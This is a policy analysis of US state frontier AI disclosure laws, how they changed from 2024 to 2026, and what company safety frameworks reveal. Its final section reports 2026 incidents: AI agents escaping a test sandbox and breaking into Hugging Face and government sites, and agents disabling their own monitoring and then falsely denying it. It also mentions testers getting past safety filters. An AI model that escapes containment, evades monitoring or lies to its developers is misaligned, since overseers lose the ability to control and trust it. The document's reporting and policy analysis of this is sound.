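Congress is to the rest of the world what the host state is to other states, since much of the cost of regulating frontier developers falls on Americans. The formula suggests that Congress will require too little disclosure. Foreign governments with many users and few developers might make up the difference, or require too much.

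### Limits in the Constitution

A state can't extend its law to every developer in the world merely by leaving out a territorial clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states can do to that commerce when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law with such large effects outside the state was almost automatically invalid, and all nine justices disagreed. States still may not favour their own businesses over outsiders, and six justices accepted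 that courts can strike down even an impartial law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The Court also treated laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state as a separate matter.

The frontier laws look fairly safe on the first two grounds. They treat developers from every state alike, and most of the burden of California's law probably falls on companies based there. Compliance costs also seem modest compared with the catastrophes that the laws concern, although a court might doubt that the disclosures do much to prevent one.

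California could face a legal challenge if it demanded a report about a model that a company had trained in Texas and used only there. The company could argue that the model had nothing to do with California. The state could answer that the company sells other models to Californians and that a loss of control in Texas could hurt them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help its law withstand this kind of challenge. However, the same clause leaves the Texas model outside New York's law.

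Developers can also object that a disclosure law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument against another California law, AB 2013, in a suit it filed in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Its scope depends on a developer's customers, since it applies to systems "publicly available to Californians for use", according to the ruling in the case, as quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026).

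xAI objects largely to what competitors could learn from its disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company told the court in January that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections and that enforcement would "gut the AI industry". xAI was predicting harm to the industry, not announcing that it would leave California. The company also argues that the law is too vague and takes its property without compensation. Its motion challenged the law on speech and property grounds only as it applied to xAI, so winning on those grounds wouldn't necessarily free other developers from the law.

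xAI has lost so far. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At a hearing on November 18, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's own recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

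However, the same court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It reasoned that the reports would force the companies to express opinions on contested political questions, and that the Constitution protects such opinions more strongly than facts about a product.

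SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date and test results. It also requires something closer to an opinion, which is the company's view of which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, and some developers think the danger is exaggerated. Letting developers set their own thresholds weakens the law but may help it in court, because a developer that doubts the risk can say so in its framework and set its thresholds accordingly. If a state prescribed the thresholds, or required every developer to describe the risk in the same terms, readers could compare frameworks more easily, but developers would have a stronger legal case against the law.

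A federal law would solve only some of these problems. Congress can regulate interstate commerce itself, and it can authorize state laws that courts might otherwise strike down for burdening that commerce too heavily. The First Amendment limits Congress as much as it limits California, so a developer that defeated a state disclosure rule on free-speech grounds could use the same argument against a federal one.

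## How the state laws have changed from one to the next

If states compete for AI developers the way Cary thought they competed for incorporations, each new frontier law should require less than the last. If Bradford's account fits better, strict laws should survive and other states should copy them. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have produced five full texts since 2024 that can be used to test these predictions, counting a bill that California's governor vetoed and a New York act that the state replaced about three months after its governor signed it. The requirements fell steeply until September 2025 and have risen a little since then, though not on every point.

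### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Disclosure was only part of the bill. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, a developer had to be able to shut the model down completely. The developer couldn't release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

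Wiener had already softened the bill by replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and accepting many, but not all, of the changes Anthropic wanted, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that 165 companies and organizations still registered their opposition. OpenAI was among the opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

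In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not say that companies would leave, but he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and worried about curtailing innovation. That concern is roughly what one would expect from the governor of a state that bears much of the economic cost. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

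SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, still covers models based on the computing used to train them. It dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost test but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it placed no duties on developers of the small, specialized models he had warned about. It mainly changed what developers of large models had to do, so the threshold can't have been his whole reason for the veto.

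### New York started from the rejected text

New York's RAISE Act began as a close copy of SB 1047, a California bill that never took effect. An early print of the act on the New York State Senate's website has almost the same list of reportable incidents, the same ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the same duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also requires a yearly audit, in nearly the same words, but leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

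By the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, it had removed the audit and the protections for whistleblowers. The remaining text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, was still stricter in several ways than any frontier law the three states have now:

- Developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- State officials could ask for the safety protocol and see everything except what federal law required the developer to redact.
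- Developers had to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.
- "Deploying" a model included using it inside the company for anything beyond development, testing or legal compliance, so the developer had to publish its protocol before putting an unreleased model to work.

New York's June text also covered some smaller models. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model may keep much of the large one's ability. The text would have covered such models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

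### What California signed in 2025

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Committee staff at the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". When Wiener announced amendments in July 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

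California and New York copied from each other that summer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) that SB 53 mirrored the bill that New York's legislature had just passed. San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 was strongest in July, when it reached the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret. By the time Newsom signed it, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. According to the hearing record kept by CalMatters, Adam Billen, who testified for the bill, said the last amendments came out of talks with the governor's administration and stakeholders and addressed "good faith concerns about large developers". The record doesn't show which company asked for which cut. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe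 the industry as divided over the bill, with Anthropic an early supporter that would have preferred a federal law.

The fines show how much weaker the texts had become. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to a note the law firm Pillsbury wrote while the bill was pending. New York's June text set flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation therefore fell from $100 million to $10 million and then to $1 million within about a year.

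The disclosure requirements fared better than the other provisions. SB 1047 and New York's June text made developers record their test results in detail but not publish them. SB 53 requires a public summary of the results with every release. It also introduced the confidential reports on internal use and brought back the whistleblower protections that New York had dropped. An employee who works on critical safety risks can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. The protection is narrower than the one in an early version of New York's bill, which covered all employees, including many contractors and unpaid advisers.

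### New York rewrote its law to match

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with a close copy of SB 53. Even the legislature's stated reasons, in the version on the New York State Senate's website, largely use California's wording. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect".

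California's milder rule displaced New York's stricter one, the reverse of the usual California effect, in which a strict rule spreads. New York's law no longer bans unsafe deployment, its maximum fines fell by nine tenths, and state officials lost the right to see an almost complete protocol. Developers no longer have to publish anything before using a model internally. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but for fewer kinds of incident. Stolen weights don't count until someone is injured, which makes the short deadline much less useful.

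The rewrite of RAISE looks like an agreement to spare companies two different sets of rules. California's governor had already signed that state's rules, and they were in force by January. Fear of losing companies is a less likely explanation, since both versions of RAISE cover developers with customers in New York wherever their offices are.

### Illinois and the comparison so far

Illinois lawmakers had several models to choose from in 2026. One bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, repeats SB 53's findings almost word for word, replacing "Legislature" with "General Assembly". Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined safety plans, child protection plans and audits. Bill Cunningham proposed a liability shield. The legislature sent Governor Pritzker SB 315, which follows the California and New York template but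 also requires audits. It passed overwhelmingly, according to MultiState. Illinois Senate Republicans, who are in the minority, described the new law on their website, without criticism, as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Pritzker said it made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

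The table compares the three laws. Each mark shows how a provision differs from the one in the column to its left.

| Provision | California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | New York, RAISE as amended (March 2026) | Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | **Weaker:** same thresholds, but only for models with a link to New York | **Stronger:** same thresholds without that limit |
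| Framework | Public, on ten topics, with a yearly review | **Stronger:** same topics, "in detail" | **Weaker:** no "in detail", and no duty until 2028 |
| Transparency report | Public, with each release | **Unchanged** | **Stronger:** machine-readable summaries |
| Internal-use reports | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | **Stronger:** the regulator must agree to any other schedule | **Unchanged** |
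| Incident deadline | 15 days | **Stronger:** 72 hours | **Unchanged** |
| Audit | None | **Unchanged** | **Stronger:** yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | **Stronger:** $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | **Unchanged** |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | **Stronger:** attorney general, plus an office that can add reporting duties by rule | **Weaker:** attorney general, plus an agency with no express power to add duties |
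| Whistleblowers | Protected | **Weaker:** no provision | **Stronger:** protected |

New York's law is stronger than California's on five points and weaker on two. Illinois's law is stronger than New York's on four points and weaker on two. The points aren't equally important, since an audit matters more than a file format. Illinois matched California by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine says that this requirement went beyond California's law, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) already includes it.

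Two stricter laws in a row are weak evidence of a trend, because that would happen a quarter of the time if a coin toss decided whether each new law was stricter than the last. The progress also looks steady only if the count starts with SB 53. Starting with SB 1047 shows a collapse followed by a small recovery. The three states also didn't act independently, since Democrats govern all of them, they worked from one template, and they finished within about ten months of each other.

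Three laws are enough to show that later states don't necessarily undercut earlier ones, since New York's and Illinois's laws are both stricter than California's on important points. Fox's weaker prediction, of too little disclosure rather than none, could still be right, because each law could be stricter than the last and yet too lenient.

A race to the bottom is unlikely to show up in new laws, because a weak law in one state wouldn't release developers from their public duties in stricter states. Any downward pressure must therefore show up when lawmakers cut provisions from a bill before passing it or amend an existing law. Lawmakers have done both; California cut the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York rewrote a law it had already passed.

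### The audit that kept coming back

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 comes from SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An early print of New York's bill used the same phrase, and so does SB 315. Illinois also took from New York the rule that the audit duty begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer.

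| Bill | What happened to the audit |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | In the bill that passed; vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE | In an early print; gone before the vote in June 2025 |
| SB 53 | Added in July 2025; gone from the final text in September |
| SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; starts in January 2028 |

New York's legislature removed the audit requirement from its bill before passing it in June, months before Hochul had any say over the bill. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition but dates its removal to the text she signed. The final version of California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can report that.

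Illinois revived the audit duty but changed it. The engrossed bill, the version one chamber had approved, bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. SB 1047 had no such rules in its audit clause and left the standards to a state agency. Other changes favour developers. SB 1047 required the auditor to list any instance of noncompliance it found, while the Illinois bill has the auditor describe "material deviations" and judge whether the company has "substantially complied". SB 1047 let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request, while the Illinois bill gives officials a redacted copy. The Illinois bill also lets the developer forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents.

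An Illinois auditor checks whether a company obeys the law and follows its own framework, not whether its models are dangerous. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the company sets that threshold far too high. The auditor can confirm that the model stayed below the threshold and give the company a clean report. The audit clause also covers only one section of the act. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another, so an auditor has no clear instruction to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

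Even so, the audit requirement is the first state duty under which an outsider with access to unredacted documents checks the company's public claims. An auditor could find that a developer promised ten tests and ran six, which a reader of the published documents might never discover. The Illinois General Assembly gave developers until January 2028, which MultiState notes leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The first reports will probably appear in 2028, since a company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving one.

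Lawmakers elsewhere are still split on whether to require audits. According to CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require them, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would leave them optional, as California and New York do. CSIS didn't expect Michigan's bill to pass soon and thought its audit requirement might be dropped, as California's was. No new bill in Michigan, Illinois, New York or California has revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

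### Utah and the White House

Utah gives the best evidence for two kinds of pressure that are hard to find in the other states. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 used the same thresholds as SB 53 for its heaviest duties. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to be used by children would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

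A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. The White House then said in a letter of February 12, 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but Senator Daniel McCay also objected that the bill would drive AI companies out of Utah. Either objection could have been enough to defeat it. McCay's is the clearest example of Cary's mechanism in the record of frontier AI legislation, even though HB 286 applied to some of the world's largest companies and Utah hosts few, if any, of their laboratories.

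Fiefia then beat McCay in a Republican state senate primary in June, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters care about many things, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI disclosure. But it does show that a Republican legislator can defy the White House on the subject and still win a primary.

Federal pressure had less effect in Illinois. Before the legislature voted, the administration had created its litigation task force and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Illinois still passed a stricter law than New York's. A letter from a Republican White House presumably influences a Republican state senate more, and if that holds generally, federal pressure will do more to keep frontier laws out of Republican states than to weaken them in Democratic ones. Utah mainly lost the incident reports that its officials would have received under HB 286.

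### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. By mid-2026 it was asking states to pass matching frontier AI laws, a strategy its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls reverse federalism.

On a charitable reading, the state laws changed what OpenAI wanted. Once it had to comply with California's law, it gained from having its competitors face the same duties everywhere, as Bradford would predict. Events in Illinois support this reading. MultiState says that a key participant in the debate suddenly changed position and explicitly backed the effort there, in the same session in which the audit requirement finally survived. In a post soon afterwards, Lehane listed audits among the elements that states should share. OpenAI would have had little reason to praise the strictest of the three laws if it had only wanted to keep the rules weak.

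The laws also changed, which supports a less charitable reading. OpenAI opposed a bill that banned unsafe releases and set fines that grew with the size of the model, but later supported a template with neither. Matching laws discourage states from adding duties, the "policy creep" that Lehane warned about. On this reading, reverse federalism gets states to agree on a level of regulation that large developers can tolerate, and Congress then makes it permanent.

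The less charitable reading explains more of the history. Between September 2024 and September 2025, legislators changed their texts to suit the companies much more than the companies changed their positions to accept those texts. The main exception is the audit requirement, which was already law in Illinois when Lehane wrote in its favour. A better test would be how OpenAI responds when a state proposes something the template lacks, such as a duty to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. If OpenAI supports such a proposal, the charitable reading will look much stronger.

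Companies have influenced these laws mainly by lobbying in the states where they expect to stay, which isn't the process Cary described. The connecting rule doesn't prevent such lobbying. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. It treats this as a sign that state experiments are working. But we would expect the same pattern if large developers had an informal veto, since the easiest duties to enact are those that most companies already perform voluntarily.

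### Colorado's retreat

In May 2026, Colorado lawmakers replaced the state's 2024 AI act with a narrower law, weeks before the act was due to take effect. The 2024 act was not a frontier-model law, but aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

Colorado's retreat was bigger than New York's, and it did not require any business to leave the state. The old act placed duties on businesses that used AI as well as on those that made it, so local employers and lenders had reason to complain to their own legislators. The frontier laws put their heavier duties on a few very large companies, most of which have no special claim to the attention of legislators in Illinois or New York, so these laws are probably easier to keep.

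Colorado's lawmakers backed down as the compliance date approached. The New York and Illinois laws haven't faced that test yet. New York's law and most of the Illinois law start in January 2027. The Illinois audit requirement, the most demanding duty in any of the three, starts a year later, which gives the industry another year to ask for changes.

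## What readers have learned from the disclosures

In the eleven months since California's disclosure law took effect, readers have learned in fairly good detail what the large developers say they plan to do about catastrophic risk, but much less about whether they carry out those plans. Most of what the public knows about this year's accidents came from company announcements and from state officials using older laws, not from the incident reports that the frontier laws require.

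Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* says that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This describes the frameworks well but is a little unfair to the law, which also requires transparency reports to summarize risk assessments and their results. A framework is mostly a set of promises, so it is useful only if the promises are definite and readers can tell when they change.

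### How definite the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Its 65 weighted criteria were adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

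A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise a good deal more without inventing new practices.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

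All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps as drastic as pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to show that they broke a promise. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

Fox's theory of interfirm costs doesn't explain this pattern very well. The gap between the median and the best practice is widest for governance, yet a company gives its rivals little by stating who can stop a release. Companies may omit such details because they want to remain free to act as they choose, or because they haven't decided them.

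The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Their results describe the frameworks as they stood before SB 53 took effect.

A later assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers the law's first five months. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3.

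| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it describes them as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, so small differences between grades mean little.

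Alibaba Cloud, in the bottom half of the table, had published no safety framework by June, although its parent company's revenue is far above $500 million. It may never have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 doesn't apply. If it has, either the law doesn't reach as far as Crowell & Moring think or the company hasn't complied. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because companies don't always publish how much computing they used.

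The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than catastrophic risk, including how companies build their models and what happens after release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the index has shown developers becoming less transparent after an initial improvement. The index's 2025 edition also came out before SB 53 took effect.

### What changes when a company revises its framework

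Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how the promises change. He collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly the company commits, what it discloses or what follows from a test result, so he counted replacing "will" with "may" but not rewording a sentence at the same strength.

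For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. That account might be a list of changes, a blog post or a marked-up copy. A change is classed as announced if the account reveals what happened to the commitment, partly announced if it only mentions the commitment or the group it belongs to, and silent if it does neither.

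Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version treats a partial announcement as a failure and the lenient version doesn't:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

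Lenient rate = silent / material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

One version of a Google DeepMind danger threshold referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Someone who read the announcement would know to check the definitions but might expect them to be more precise than before.

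In its first framework, OpenAI promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The second framework leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentions this. Companies do announce some unwelcome changes. Meta's list of changes, for example, includes replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach its high-risk threshold.

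Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments to their frameworks, and including these lowers the share to 48%. The new commitments don't necessarily offset the weakening of existing ones, because a promise to stop training matters more than a promise to hold an annual review.

Under the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Under the lenient standard, the rates are 33% and 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Companies seem about equally likely to mention the general area of a change in either case, but vaguer about what changed when they weakened a commitment.

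### Why a justification isn't enough

All three state laws require a company to explain why it made a material change, but they don't require it to list everything that changed.

A longer account of a policy revision does not necessarily announce a larger share of the changes. In February 2026 Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the largest revision of its voluntary framework. It explained at length why it no longer thought certain promises to pause on its own were realistic. By Zhu's count, Anthropic clearly announced 28 of 86 material changes in that account. It did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of a smaller revision announced 14 of 27 changes.

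A marked-up copy, or redline, solves most of the problem of identifying changes. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic clearly announced only three in the accompanying text. A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken a promise, so Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a promise.

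A cheaper remedy is for developers to keep dated copies of every version, which would cost them almost nothing. Anyone who has both versions can compare them by computer, and Zhu's own study used an AI model for the first pass. Outsiders could therefore make up for a poor explanation as long as the old text remains available under a clear version number. Companies don't always do this. Meta replaced its 2025 framework with an altered text under the same version number, dropping words that had covered models that only matched the frontier.

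xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, on June 30, 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of them weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. The previous text had set a limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. The new one refers to "risk acceptance criteria" without that number. SB 53's justification rule was in force by then. xAI may have published a justification that Zhu missed, or may argue that the changes were not material in the law's sense, which SB 53 doesn't define. On this evidence, though, California's attorney general has good reason to ask.

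Zhu's figures depend on judgements that Claude, Anthropic's model, made under his direction. Other runs of Claude checked the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. Relying on Claude is awkward in a study that compares Anthropic with its rivals, although the results were not flattering to the company.

Reviewing the disputed cases lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes that first looked silent turned out to be vaguely mentioned somewhere. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 cases and often disagreed with him about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Their agreement with his codes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates were still close to his, at 52% and 55%, compared with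 his 58% on the same sample.

The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. If one announced change is enough to count a whole section as announced, the strict rate falls to 49%. It seems safe to believe that companies fail to spell out about half or more of their changes, but the exact percentage seems unreliable.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document in addition to its voluntary framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and had revised it three times by late July 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, thirteen months after the second version of its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

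Anthropic's document usefully sorts risks into tiers, including tiers for harmful manipulation that the company introduced in March. The company also promises a list of changes, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update, which goes beyond SB 53. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document. In the June entry of its list of changes, the company says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the old text, readers can't check whether the threshold rose or fell.

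Splitting promises between two documents also makes them easier to lose. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy described planned security audits that would probably include independent checks of the company's threat modelling and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The nearest replacement was a statement in the compliance document that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu found nothing in the announcement connecting the two passages.

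The split between compliance and voluntary documents may also affect enforcement. If a company treats the compliance document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, it may escape the law's penalty for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary document. A state could still sue over the broken promise under its general law against misleading the public, as California has done in a related case.

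### What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

A developer's most capable models are often available only to its own staff, and SB 53 leaves much about them to confidential summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should reveal about such use. A company could presumably comply with the California law by submitting a page of general statements.

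Charnock and colleagues suggest questions with definite answers, such as how long a model usually works without a person steering it, what share of the changes to the company's training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool the software that monitors it. Developers could publish rounded figures and give regulators the rest in confidence. Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers would still help a rival or embarrass the company.

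Outsiders with access have learned things that no published document would have revealed. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. British and American government testers got access to unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found ways around them.

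A report can accurately list a company's safeguards even if nobody, including the company, knows how well they work. The companies that gave testers access to try to break their safeguards did so voluntarily, since SB 53 doesn't require it. Even the Illinois audits will check a company's compliance rather than test its safeguards this way.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not realize what had happened until Hugging Face told it days later. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes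 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. The clause on loss of control applies only when someone is killed or injured, and no deaths or injuries are known. The damage also seems to have been far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining clause, on deception, excludes tests designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, and that agents able to attack a company without human direction make a catastrophic cyberattack more likely. OpenAI could answer that escaping from a test environment isn't deception. If OpenAI filed a report, it is confidential.

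New York's June 2025 text would probably have fitted this incident better. It made a model's action reportable if no user had requested it and it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The state repealed that text in March, four months before the attack.

OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government health portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has broken into, and the injury requirement would probably have excluded this breach too. Later in September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with SEC and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents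 involving its AI models*. It found this while reviewing its models' past behaviour.

| Incident | How it came to light | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian health portal, June | The Australian government learned of it in September | Probably not, without an injury |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced it on July 21 | Doubtful; only the deception clause might apply |
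| SEC and Census Bureau websites | OpenAI disclosed it in September after an internal review | Probably not |
| Agents disabled internal monitoring | OpenAI disclosed it in October | Possibly, under the deception clause |

The October case comes closest to the statute's wording because it involved deception of the developer outside a test. OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The developer would still have a duty to report this only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did.

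Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made little difference in any of these cases. California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't start while a company is unaware of what its agents have done. The definition of an incident and the quality of the company's monitoring mattered more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions that attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress about cyber incidents at several frontier laboratories, including OpenAI's rivals.

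### What the attorneys general found out

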